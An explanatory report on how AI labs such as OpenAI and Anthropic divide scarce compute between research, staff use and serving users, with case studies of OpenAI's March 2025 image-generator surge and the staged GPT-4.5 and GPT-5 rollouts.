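# How AI labs shift computing power between research and serving users around product launches

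## How AI labs divide their computing power, and how a machine changes jobs

Companies build and run large AI models on the same kinds of chip: graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, along with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The industry uses the word "compute" for the chips a company can use and the time it has on them. Compute is scarce and expensive, and a company that launches a popular product may not have enough to answer every request. It can then take chips from its researchers, limit what users may do, shut something else down or rent more chips. The best-documented cases date from 2025 and 2026 and involve OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), the Chinese lab DeepSeek and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also develops AI models.

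### Three uses of the same chips

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, grouped the company's uses of compute into three categories in a May 2026 podcast interview. A machine transcript is available on sozai.app under the title *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

The first use of computing power is model development. This includes training runs, which are long jobs that use many linked chips to produce or improve a model. It also includes a great deal of work that never reaches the public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list experiments at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, and models that the developer never releases.

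Anthropic's employees use another share of its computing power when they run the company's models to do their work. Rao said that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, writes more than 90% of its code. He also said that if the company barred its staff from using the models, the freed chips could serve billions of dollars' worth of customer demand. Anthropic forgoes that revenue because it expects the models to help it build their successors faster.

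Labs use the remaining chips for serving, also called inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests from users and from businesses that build on it.

The episode description for Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026) mentions daily meetings to divide compute among the three. Rao said each team explains what it would do with more chips, and the group compares the likely returns while reserving a minimum for model development. He said the company can adjust the division "on a relatively short time horizon", but didn't say how short.

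A launch upsets the division because traffic can multiply within hours, much faster than a lab can add capacity. As Rao pointed out, nobody can order a gigawatt of compute and receive it the next week. (Data centres are commonly measured by the electricity they draw.) A month before the interview, Anthropic had signed for five gigawatts of TPUs that would only start to arrive in 2027, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found contracts that start as late as 2031. So the company has to buy capacity for demand it can only guess at. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

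Demand can fall quickly too. Sebastian Herrera and Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Rao said that buying too much compute puts a lab out of business, while buying too little leaves it unable to serve its customers or keep up with its competitors.

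### Anthropic's division in the first half of 2026

Labs rarely publish how they split their compute. Anthropic came closest on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company reported $8.945 billion in these expenses for the six months to the end of June, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier.

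That total comes from the filing, but the share spent on serving users is an estimate. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts it at less than a third, with most of the rest going to research and development. The filing's cost of revenue, which is what it costs to supply paying customers, allows a rough check. Herrera and Kahn give it as $2.4 billion, up 135% from the year before.

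| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.163bn | $16.286bn | Filing, quoted by EconoTimes |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.334bn | $8.945bn | Filing, quoted by EconoTimes |
| Cost of revenue | about $1.0bn | $2.4bn | Filing, quoted by Kahn; 2025 worked back from the 135% rise |
| Cost of revenue ÷ compute | about 44% | about 27% | Arithmetic |

The 27% roughly agrees with Downing's estimate, but cost of revenue may include things other than chips, and it may leave out the cost of answering people who use Claude for free. In the press coverage, Herrera and Kahn also attribute $9.7 billion to computing and infrastructure for research and development. That is wrong, because it is more than the company's entire compute bill. The figure is most likely the whole research and development budget, including salaries. The published figures also don't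 separate staff use, so the three uses that Rao described appear as two.

Serving seems to have taken a smaller share than before. According to a chart on the data site Voronoi, Anthropic earlier spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference, so serving took 40% of the total. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue rose fourteenfold while the cost of providing the service little more than doubled, and most of the additional compute spending went to development.

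The bill also grew very fast within the year. Forlini gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first, and the investment-research site Sacra reports $9.863 billion for the third. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts all of 2023 at $433 million. This growth makes it hard to tell from spending whether computing power was reallocated. A company adding chips that fast can give customers a larger share by assigning them the new machines, without taking any from researchers.

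### Ways to meet a surge

A lab that has underestimated demand has six main options, and it can combine them.

- It can reallocate, moving chips it already controls from research or staff use to serving. Customers get their answers and the next model comes later.
- It can ration. Queues, slower answers and higher prices all hold demand down to the available capacity, and so do rate limits, which cap how much a user may ask of a model in a given period.
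- It can stage the release, giving the model to some groups of users, usually those who pay most, before others.
- Engineers can make the model cheaper to run, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely or by sending easy questions to a smaller model. Rao said that each step from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.7 brought a gain of this kind, with smaller ones between releases.
- It can close another product and use its chips.
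- It can rent. Chips available at short notice cost more: Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.72 in the third, and Sacra reports that the company blamed the accompanying fall in its profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

A rate limit takes effect as soon as someone changes a setting, while leasing chips requires a seller with idle ones. The time it takes to reallocate machines depends on what has to be done to each one.

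### From training to serving, step by step

Labs' machines come in nodes, servers that usually hold eight chips each. The software differs from company to company, but turning a node from training to serving goes roughly like this:

1. Save the run's state. The training program pauses and writes a checkpoint to storage. This contains the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the running averages that guide the next adjustments, and the run's place in its data. Labs save checkpoints regularly anyway, because chips fail. Without a fresh one, the run loses whatever it did since the last.
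2. Release the node. The scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines, ends the training job, clears the chips' memory and lists the node as free.
3. Load the finished model. The node starts the serving software, copies the model's weights from storage and spreads them across its chips.
4. Test it. Automated checks send sample questions and compare the answers, the speed and the memory use with those of nodes already at work.
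5. Join the pool. A load balancer, which distributes incoming requests, adds the node to its list and usually sends it a little traffic before the full load.

To go back, the load balancer stops sending new requests, the node finishes the answers in progress, and the training program reloads its checkpoint.

A hypothetical case, in which all the numbers are assumed, shows how long switching from training to serving might take. A lab pauses a training run on 100 nodes and uses them to serve a model with a trillion weights, which fill 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. The model in training also has a trillion weights, but its checkpoint needs about 12 bytes for each, or 12,000 gigabytes in total. If every node writes 5 gigabytes a second, saving the checkpoint takes 12,000 ÷ 500 = 24 seconds. Releasing the nodes and starting the serving software takes another two minutes. Each node then reads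 the full serving model at 10 gigabytes a second, which takes 100 seconds. With five minutes for tests, the total is 544 seconds, or about nine minutes.

The storage system is the weak point in this example, because 100 nodes reading at that speed need a total of 1,000 gigabytes a second. If the storage can deliver only 200, loading takes 500 seconds and the whole switch takes about 16 minutes. So if a real switch takes days, copying files is probably not the reason.

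### What slows the switch

The example assumed that the serving software already worked on the chips. Engineers have to adapt programs tuned for Nvidia's GPUs to run on TPUs or Trainium, and test them on each. Rao said that Anthropic could now put almost any type of chip to work very quickly, but that a year or two earlier it would have struggled to absorb a mixed batch quickly. The company built its own compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a particular chip, and a layer of software that places each job on suitable hardware. Forlini reports that this layer now also covers AMD's GPUs, and that Anthropic describes it as the product of years of investment. OpenAI has had less need for such software. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the research group Epoch AI's estimate of how much compute each large developer uses, describes OpenAI's chips as predominantly Nvidia's,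 whereas Trainium plausibly made up over half of Anthropic's at the end of 2025.

Even among chips of the same brand, differences in memory can change how many nodes a model needs. Eight chips with 80 gigabytes each hold 640 gigabytes, too little for the one-terabyte model, so each copy would need at least two nodes. Eight chips with 192 gigabytes each hold 1,536 gigabytes, which leaves room for the working memory that every conversation takes up.

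A large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange results at every step over very fast links, normally within one site. A copy of a finished model needs fast links only among the chips that hold it, plus a connection to the public. Labs can therefore split a training cluster into serving nodes fairly easily, but they can't combine serving nodes scattered over several sites into a training cluster. Location also causes smaller problems, because somebody has to copy the weights to the site and some customers require that their data stay in a particular country.

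Contracts can prevent a lab from reassigning chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to labs' models through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI notes that a lab may not control the chips behind those services and so may be unable to use them for research. These chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The three companies also compete with Anthropic, which warned investors that they might put their own needs first.

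Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, about 70% of it non-cancellable. Under non-cancellable terms, Anthropic can't hand the chips back, but it can change what they are used for. If demand fell, it would make sense to give the spare machines to researchers.

Finally, a large training run may be unable to shrink. It splits one model across a fixed arrangement of chips, and if it loses a few nodes, the whole run stops until engineers restart it in a new arrangement. Labs must therefore often choose between pausing the whole run and leaving it alone. Small experiments are much easier to interrupt, and they may use most of the computing power that labs could shift. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and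 development compute in 2024. They put the share at about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers. These are estimates of spending over a year, though, and the remainder includes training runs for unreleased models, which may be just as hard to shrink.

### Where training and serving overlap

Some research compute already does much the same work as serving. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, the model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts takes much of the computing. Rao called the method "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function", and Denain and Wu also treat it as inference-heavy. Nodes that generate attempts already run a model the way serving nodes do, so they should be among the easiest to switch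 to serving customers. Anthropic's accounts classify computing by its purpose, so much of the large development share may also have been inference.

Oracle's co-chief executive asked Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data centre team, how OpenAI splits its compute. "Let's stop talking about training versus inference," Hoeschele replied, according to The Information. He explained that models would ideally run all the time, continually sampling and training. He was partly describing an ideal, and he didn't answer the question. OpenAI still has to decide how many chips to use for the public's requests at a given hour.

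### Kinds of evidence

Outsiders learn about these decisions from four kinds of source. One is company notices, such as an email about new limits or a post on a status page. These are good evidence of what users faced and when it started, but weaker evidence of the cause, because the company chooses which reason to give. They also seldom include the number of chips involved.

An executive's remark is often the only evidence of how a lab moves chips between research and serving users. Executives know the facts, but they speak when it suits them and usually give no numbers. Five months before Anthropic filed to sell shares, Rao called it the most efficient user of compute among the leading labs but offered no outside measurement.

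Regulatory filings are the best evidence about money, because a company that misleads investors in one risks legal penalties. Even so, Anthropic labels its prospectus preliminary and open to change. A bigger limitation is that the figures cover three or six months at a time, so they would not reveal whether a lab had switched a tenth of its research chips to serving customers for a week.

Anonymous reports and leaked documents sometimes give internal numbers that companies withhold, but readers can rarely check them at the time. Press reports put Anthropic's cloud compute spending for 2025 at $6.8 billion, about 42% of OpenAI's, while a leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's computing capacity, measured in electrical power, at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI, which uses both figures, notes the tension between them and suggests several explanations, including Anthropic's cheaper chips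 and its growth late in the year. Anthropic's filings have since supported the spending figure. According to Sacra, they show $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025, so the reported total implies about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with $2.0 billion in the third.

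## OpenAI's image generator, March 2025: chips taken from research

In March 2025 OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT, and within a day demand exceeded the company's expectations. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in May 2025 that OpenAI had taken compute from its researchers to keep the generator running, and Greg Brockman, the president, said the same that December. Neither said how much compute was moved. Their statements are the only direct evidence of the transfer, so it matters how well they match what users saw at the time and what OpenAI's engineers said afterwards.

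### The first week

OpenAI was already short of chips before it launched the image generator, which it built into its GPT-4o model. A month earlier, it had delayed another model, GPT-4.5, for some subscribers because it was "out of GPUs", Altman wrote in a post quoted by TechPowerUp.

- Tuesday 25 March: OpenAI released the generator. In OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), the company promised access from that day to free users as well as to subscribers on its Plus, Pro and Team plans.
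- 26 March: Altman wrote on X that images were much more popular than the company had expected. Free users would have to wait "for awhile", according to the post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI delays rollout of ChatGPT's image generator to free users*.
- 27 March: "Our GPUs are melting," Altman wrote, announcing temporary rate limits while engineers made the generator more efficient. He promised free users three images a day "soon" but, as Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral image-generation AI is 'melting' OpenAI's GPUs*, pointed out, he didn't give the size of the new limits. They applied to paying users, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's 'GPUs are melting' over Ghibli trend, places limits for paid users*. (The trend was for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company.) On the same day OpenAI began to let free users in gradually, as two of its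 engineering heads told Orosz (2025), in *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images*.
- 29–30 March: Free access spread over the weekend, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's built-in image generator for ChatGPT is now available to free users*.
- Monday 31 March: ChatGPT gained a million users in one hour. Altman, in a post quoted by TechSpot, recalled that the original ChatGPT had needed five days to gain that many. He also warned users to expect late releases, faults and slow service, as recounted in eDiscovery Today's *Capacity Issues Will Cause OpenAI Product Delays, Says Altman* (2025). Anyone with GPU capacity "in 100k chunks" should call, he added in a post that NDTV reproduced.
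- 1 April: Altman announced that all free users now had the generator, NDTV reported. Some subscribers replied that they still faced limits themselves, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Viral Image Generator Is Now Available To Free Users*.

During the surge, Altman asked users to "please chill on generating images" because his staff needed sleep (Morris, 2025, *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT in just 60 minutes*). Orosz writes that the limits went back to normal "shortly after the peak" but gives no date.

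Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, soon posted that more than 130 million people had made more than 700 million images in the first week, as reported in Business Standard's *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom*. OpenAI repeated both numbers three weeks later in *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025). They work out to about five images per person and 100 million images a day, or nearly 1,200 a second.

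Orosz gives another figure, 100 million new sign-ups in the same week, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's post. That would average nearly 600,000 an hour, including the first two days, when only subscribers could use the generator. The hour Altman posted about would have been less than twice that average. Lightcap's figures are safer to rely on. They are also more useful here, because someone who signs up and never makes an image puts little load on the GPUs.

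### Why an image needs more compute than an answer

A chatbot writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Each token takes another pass through the model, so a 300-word answer needs about 400 passes.

GPT-4o starts an image in much the same way. *New Image Generator for OpenAI API* explains that the model uses the parts it has already generated to predict the next part. According to Orosz, the model produces a grid of image tokens, and a decoder turns the grid into a picture over several passes, starting with a blur and sharpening it each time. Orosz also describes checks that compare the picture with OpenAI's content rules during this process and stop it if the picture breaks them. So an image needs its own string of tokens and then a rendering stage that text doesn't have.

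OpenAI's April prices for developers give a rough idea of the difference. The company charged $40 per million image tokens, or about $0.02 for a low-quality square image, $0.07 for a medium-quality one and $0.19 for a high-quality one. At that rate, a low-quality image costs as much as 500 tokens and a high-quality one as much as 4,750, about twelve times as many as in the 300-word answer. The prices include any profit margin, so they don't measure compute directly.

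People also rarely make just one image. According to Orosz, the model repeats the same operations when a user asks for a small change, so moving an arrow can take about as much computation as drawing the original.

Multiplying the number of images requested per second by the seconds each one takes gives a rough estimate of how many were in progress at once. OpenAI warned in its launch post that images would often take up to a minute. If every image had taken a full minute, an average of about 69,000 would have been in progress at any moment that week. OpenAI hasn't said how many images one chip can work on at the same time. The generator would have needed about 69,000 chips if each handled one image at a time, or about 7,000 if each handled ten.

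In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), puts the company's total compute at 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 0.6 gigawatts would run 400,000 chips. Images would have taken between 2% and 17% of them, and the peaks must have been higher. That is a lot for a product that hadn't existed a week earlier. If requests keep arriving faster than the chips can finish them, the wait grows until the company turns users away or finds more chips.

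### How OpenAI coped

OpenAI restricted free users' access, limited subscribers' use and appealed for chips to rent. At the same time, its engineers rebuilt the generator while people were using it. In the original version, each image tied up a GPU and memory until it was finished, and an interruption lost all the work. Sulman Choudhry, ChatGPT's head of engineering, told Orosz that the team decided to replace this design on the first or second night and built the new one in a few days and nights. After that, when the load was too high, the system queued free users' requests and processed them when it had spare capacity.

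A queue moves work from the busiest hours into quieter ones, so a company can get by with enough chips for something closer to the average load. Each image still takes the same amount of computing.

Orosz also reports that the team kept the site responsive by "applying rate limits and increasing compute allocations". He published this on 13 May, a week before Altman's remarks about research began to circulate. His account partly supports those remarks because OpenAI gave ChatGPT more compute during the surge, but he doesn't say where that compute came from.

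The same article's summary seems to conflict with the account of OpenAI taking chips from research. It describes ChatGPT as heavily short of GPUs a year earlier and as having since solved that problem, so that it was now "everything constrained", with databases and other systems running out too. Both accounts may still be true. If ChatGPT's engineers received chips from research, their shortage would have eased while the researchers' got worse. Orosz also writes that the image generator hit a compute bottleneck.

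In *Issues with new sign ups*, OpenAI traced failed sign-ups and logins between 30 March and 1 April mainly to an overloaded database. Apps that automatically retried failed requests made the overload worse. OpenAI added capacity, limited requests and temporarily restricted traffic from some regions. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT itself had been unavailable at times, so Orosz's description of a launch with no major outages seems too favorable.

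The million sign-ups in an hour, probably the best-known number from the episode, are therefore poor evidence of a GPU shortage. The limits Altman announced on 27 March are much better evidence, because they were specifically for image generation and he announced them three days before the database trouble began.

### "Borrowing" and "sacrificing"

Altman spoke about research in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. A clip was circulating by 20 May 2025, and the full interview came out on 12 June. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things*, Okemwa reports that the "unnatural things" included borrowing computing capacity from research and slowing the release of features. Altman said that OpenAI didn't have hundreds of thousands of GPUs "spinning idly". He added that making an image is "not exactly like a low compute task", as quoted in Okemwa's *Sam Altman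 says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect forced OpenAI to do a lot...*.

Brockman gave this account in a video that OpenAI posted on X in December. Business Insider covered it on the 18th, according to Ground News' *OpenAI has a circular 'compute flywheel' chart* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes him as saying that when the image launch went viral, OpenAI lacked the compute to keep it going, so it took "a bunch of compute from research" for deployment, meaning serving users. He called the decisions "very painful" and said they amounted to "sacrificing the future for the present".

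Taken literally, Altman's reported reference to borrowing implies a temporary arrangement, while Brockman's reference to sacrifice implies a lasting loss. But "borrowing" may not be Altman's own word, since neither of Okemwa's articles puts it in quotation marks. In DataFunTalk's loose transcript of the full interview, *Sam Altman Reveals the 'Stargate' AI Infrastructure Blueprint and Its $500B Future*, Altman says that OpenAI had to reallocate compute from research, which doesn't imply that it would be given back.

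Altman and Brockman could both be right. If OpenAI moved 10,000 chips for two weeks and then returned them, its researchers still lost about 3.4 million chip-hours. They would recover that time only if the company later gave research more than its usual share. Altman may have been thinking of the chips and Brockman of the lost time. Brockman also had seven more months to see how the delay affected research, though by then he had more reason to make the effect sound serious.

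Neither man disclosed how many chips OpenAI moved, for how long, or which projects were delayed, including whether it paused a large training run or only small experiments. The damage to research could therefore have been trivial or serious. If the company moved a tenth of its research chips for two weeks, researchers lost the equivalent of about a day and a half of normal work. If it moved half of them for two months, they lost a month. Brockman's language fits the second case far better, but OpenAI's other statements are equally consistent with both.

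Altman's warning about late releases doesn't narrow this down much, because he didn't name any. One release that outsiders can check came roughly on time. On launch day OpenAI said developers would get the image model within "the next few weeks", and it delivered on 23 April, 29 days after the launch. Around the time of the warning, Altman also announced a language model that people could run on their own hardware, due "in the coming months", in a post dated 31 March and quoted by TechSpot.

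### How quickly the chips moved

Nobody at OpenAI has said when the company moved the chips, but the timing can be narrowed to eight weeks. OpenAI had no reason to respond to the surge before 25 March, and Altman was describing the response in the past tense by 20 May.

OpenAI probably moved the chips in the first few days. Brockman said the move was meant to meet demand from the viral launch, and chips that arrived in late April would have missed the heaviest demand. OpenAI started to admit free users on 27 March and had admitted all of them by 1 April, while the load was still climbing. Its capacity to make images must therefore have risen sharply in less than a week, and any research chips that contributed must have switched to serving users in that time. If nodes can switch in minutes, a few days would leave plenty of time to decide which chips to take.

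Research may not have supplied most of the increase. The rebuilt generator and the queue helped, and some of the extra chips may have been new. In the post about GPT-4.5 that TechPowerUp quotes, Altman had said that tens of thousands of GPUs would arrive the following week, with hundreds of thousands "coming soon". Part of that delivery may have come into service just as the images went viral.

New chips also make it harder to work out when research recovered. Friar's figures imply that OpenAI's compute roughly tripled during 2025, or grew about 10% a month if growth was steady. If OpenAI had moved a tenth of its chips from research to serving users, it could have replaced them with a single month's deliveries and left the original chips where they were. In that case, even OpenAI might not be able to say when research got its chips back. The record supports a move to serving within days but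 doesn't show how quickly research regained the capacity.

### The case for more data centres

Brockman was speaking in a company video about why OpenAI needed more compute. The company followed it with a chart of what it called its compute flywheel, in which more compute leads to better products and better products lead to more revenue. Gizmodo read the video partly as a justification for data centres that OpenAI didn't have the revenue to pay for, and partly as a convenient excuse that the company had fallen behind because its products were too popular. Google's Gemini 3 model had recently won much praise, and Altman had responded by declaring a "code red" at OpenAI.

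Altman had a similar motive in May. Much of his interview with Chang concerned Stargate, OpenAI's plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, and he told her that "more compute means we can give you more AI", as Okemwa quotes him. Other executives have since made the same argument. Friar wrote in January 2026 that more compute would have brought faster growth, and in June Brockman told a conference that the world wouldn't have enough compute to satisfy demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. The complaints of March 2025 were also useful publicity. OpenAI closed a $40 billion funding round that same week, TechSpot noted, and investors are unlikely to mind hearing that a product is so popular that it overloads the company's chips.

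Altman had described the transfer in May, about seven months before Brockman's video, so OpenAI didn't invent it to explain away Gemini 3. The earlier date doesn't resolve the rest of the objection, because the company wanted more data centres in May as much as it did in December.

OpenAI's actions in March are more persuasive. It withheld the generator from free users a day after promising it to them, put limits on paying customers, and warned everyone to expect delays. This annoyed people, and a company with plenty of idle chips would have had little reason to do it. The engineering heads also mentioned the extra compute in passing, in an article about keeping software running under heavy load, where they weren't arguing for more data centres.

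Only Altman and Brockman have said that the chips came from research, and none of this proves it. They were probably telling the truth. OpenAI needed a large number of chips within days, and research, which already used billions of dollars' worth of compute a year, was an obvious place to find them. The size of the sacrifice is more doubtful, because they had the most incentive to exaggerate it and OpenAI has given no figures for it.

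OpenAI also may not have needed to take chips from research. It could have kept the generator for subscribers until it had more chips, or left the limits in place for longer. Instead, it started letting free users in on the same day that Altman said the GPUs were melting. The first week's images would have sold for about $49 million at the medium price OpenAI later charged developers, but it gave many of them away. BGR suggested it did so because people who came for the free pictures might stay for other features and eventually pay. Research lost its chips partly because OpenAI wanted those users. Anthropic, by contrast, says it keeps a minimum of compute for model development.

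## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, 2025: access staged by subscription tier

OpenAI ran short of chips for GPT-4.5 a month before it launched the image generator, and it made customers wait. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, ran short again, and published an order of priority for its customers. OpenAI didn't report taking chips from research on either occasion. It may still have taken some, since the public learned of the March transfer only when Altman mentioned it about two months later.

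### GPT-4.5: a six-day wait

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest chat model at the time, on 27 February 2025. In a post that VentureBeat reproduces, Altman wrote that the company had wanted to give it to Plus and Pro subscribers together but had been growing a lot and was "out of GPUs". He said OpenAI would add tens of thousands of GPUs the next week and then give Plus subscribers access. "This isn't how we want to operate," he wrote, but surges in growth were hard to predict.

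OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes the order of access, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's largest model GPT-4.5 is now available for ChatGPT Plus* (2025) gives the date of the second stage.

| Customers | Price | Access to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro subscribers | $200 a month | 27 February |
| Developers on any paid tier | $75 per million tokens in, $150 out | 27 February |
| Plus subscribers | $20 a month | All of them by 5 March |
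| Team subscribers | $30 a month | Promised for the week of 3 March |
| Enterprise and Edu (large organisations and universities) | Negotiated | Promised for the week of 10 March |

OpenAI kept its promise to Plus subscribers, who got access after six days. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that the new chips arrived in the same week. TechSpot wrote that OpenAI already had the chips and only needed technicians to install them, but Altman didn't say this in his post. If OpenAI had about 400,000 chips, an estimate based on its power figure for 2024, 20,000 more would have added 5% and 80,000 would have added 20%.

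The model's price shows why a few hundred thousand chips might not have been enough. GPT-4o cost developers $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so GPT-4.5 was 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times as expensive for output, as ITdaily's *OpenAI faces GPU shortage at launch GPT-4.5* points out. Prices are only a rough guide to computing power. But if each GPT-4.5 token took 15 times as much computing power as a GPT-4o token, and Plus subscribers moved a tenth of their use to the new model, their load on the chips would be 0.9 + (0.1 × 15) = 2.4 times what it was before. If the true ratio were half as large, the load would still rise by 65%. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, according to NBC New York, and TechSpot reports that GPT-4o had already been slow for weeks.

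OpenAI also warned developers in the launch post that GPT-4.5 needed so much compute that the company was considering whether to keep offering it to them "as we balance supporting current capabilities with building future models". This is the clearest link OpenAI drew in this episode between serving customers and doing research.

In April 2025, when OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-4.1, it announced that it would switch GPT-4.5 off for developers on 14 July. Its written announcement gave a different reason: GPT-4.1 did as well or better at many tasks, with lower costs and shorter delays. Lower costs largely mean using fewer chips, so the two reasons overlap. OpenAI didn't say there whether the chips it saved would go to research or to other customers.

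### How staging rations chips

Staging limits how many people may use a model, rather than how much each of them may ask of it.

Suppose a lab has enough spare chips to serve a new model to 500,000 people, and it has 300,000 subscribers who pay $200 a month and 10 million who pay $20. If it admits all 10.3 million on the first day, either they wait a long time for answers or the lab sets usage limits so low that the model is hardly worth having. If it starts with the $200 subscribers, they get good service, and the lab still has room for 200,000 of the $20 subscribers. It can admit the rest as it installs more chips.

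Starting small also lets the lab measure how heavily 300,000 people use the model over a few days and estimate how many chips the next 10 million will need. OpenAI had no such figures when it promised its image generator to free users on the first day, and it had to withdraw the promise a day later.

The lab still has to decide who gets access first. It could hold a lottery or admit people in the order they apply. OpenAI prioritized individual subscribers by the price of their plan, which was convenient because they were already divided into tiers. What people pay is also a rough guide to how much they want the model, although it depends on what they can afford too.

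OpenAI didn't need to stagger access for developers, because they pay for every token. GPT-4.5 was priced at 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, so most of them had good reason to use it sparingly. Subscribers pay a flat fee however many questions they ask, so the lab has to manage their demand with staggered release dates or usage limits.

### GPT-5: nearly everyone at once

OpenAI began releasing GPT-5 to almost all its users on 7 August 2025. 9to5Mac (2025) called this a pleasant surprise, because other models had gone to the highest-paying customers first. The release still came in batches, though not by price. A day later, the site's writer had GPT-5 on an iPhone but not on a Mac or the web. Altman said that reaching everyone was "taking a bit longer" and that traffic from developers had about doubled in 24 hours. TBPN Digest (2025), summarising a report in The Verge, said that a week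 later OpenAI was out of GPU capacity and ChatGPT was setting new user records every day.

Many subscribers were also unhappy that GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, because they missed the old model's warmer manner. Some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Fortune (2025) reported in August that OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back.

On 10 August Altman also announced a large increase in reasoning limits for Plus subscribers, in a post quoted by Dataconomy. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so it produces many more tokens and uses more chip time. OpenAI was therefore giving its $20 subscribers more of a compute-heavy service three days into a surge. It described the increase as temporary and said it would settle the capacity trade-offs later.

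Altman published those trade-offs within two days. OpenAI would satisfy demand in this order, according to the list that The Stack reproduces:

1. People already paying for ChatGPT would get more total use than they had before GPT-5.
2. Developers would get the capacity that OpenAI had already allocated or promised to them. This left room for their traffic to grow by about 30%.
3. Free users would get a better service.
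4. New demand from developers would come last.

He expected the shortage to ease because OpenAI would roughly double its fleet of available chips over the next five months.

A margin of 30% was thin for customers whose traffic had just doubled in a day. VentureBeat interpreted the list to mean that developers who already had contracts would get the first claim on GPT-5 and others might have to wait. Doubling the whole fleet in five months means growing it by about 15% a month, or 30% in about two months. If developers received their share of the new chips, creating the same amount of room again would take roughly that long.

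VentureBeat also noted that Altman didn't give the fleet's current size, which makes the promise hard to check. OpenAI's later figures show its compute roughly tripling over 2025. At a steady rate, it would have grown only 1.6-fold in five months, so OpenAI would have had to add chips faster than its average for the year to keep the promise. It may well have done so, but annual figures don't show growth within the year.

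Price explains only part of the order. OpenAI put free users ahead of new developers, who would have paid for every token and brought in more immediate revenue per chip. As in March, it probably hoped that some free users would eventually pay, and a better free service also gave them less reason to try a competitor's.

### Where research stood

Research isn't on Altman's list. The simplest explanation is that he was dividing only the chips used to serve users, and that OpenAI decided research's share separately. He was talking to customers about the extra demand from GPT-5.

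The 30% limit supports this reading. OpenAI's researchers used many chips, and the company could have served more developers by reassigning some of those chips. Altman's estimate that there was room for 30% makes sense only if he was treating the supply of chips for serving as fixed, at least for the next few weeks.

But leaving research off the list didn't guarantee it any computing power. Altman set no minimum for research, and OpenAI had taken chips from its researchers less than five months earlier. The list is also consistent with research getting only what customers left over. The argument from the 30% makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

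Altman didn't say how OpenAI would divide the new chips either. Research could have gained chips while its share of the total fell. For example, if research and serving each had 50 chips and OpenAI added 100 more, 80 of them for serving, research would have 70 chips, but its share would fall from 50% to 35%. In a 2026 essay on its infrastructure, OpenAI wrote that demand for its products helps it decide where to add capacity, which would fit such a shift. Outsiders would need to know how many chips research had before and after the launch to tell whether one happened in 2025, and OpenAI hasn't published those numbers.

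### Shortage or sales tactic?

A company with plenty of chips might also serve its highest-paying customers first. A week of exclusive access makes a $200 subscription more attractive, and paying customers are profitable to serve. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported in December that OpenAI's "compute margin" had risen from 52% at the end of 2024 to 70% in October 2025. Compute margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. OpenAI said it hadn't released the figures and declined to comment further.

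Altman also had a reason to impress investors, because OpenAI was reportedly still discussing the $40 billion funding round that it closed a month later. One commenter under Slashdot's *OpenAI Sam Altman Says the Company Is 'Out of GPUs'* called Altman's post "a call for more investor money". Another thought OpenAI might be telling the truth, because it seemed stupid to refuse customers' money when competition was so strong. That defence is weak, because Plus subscribers were already paying and OpenAI would collect their $20 whether they got GPT-4.5 that week or the next.

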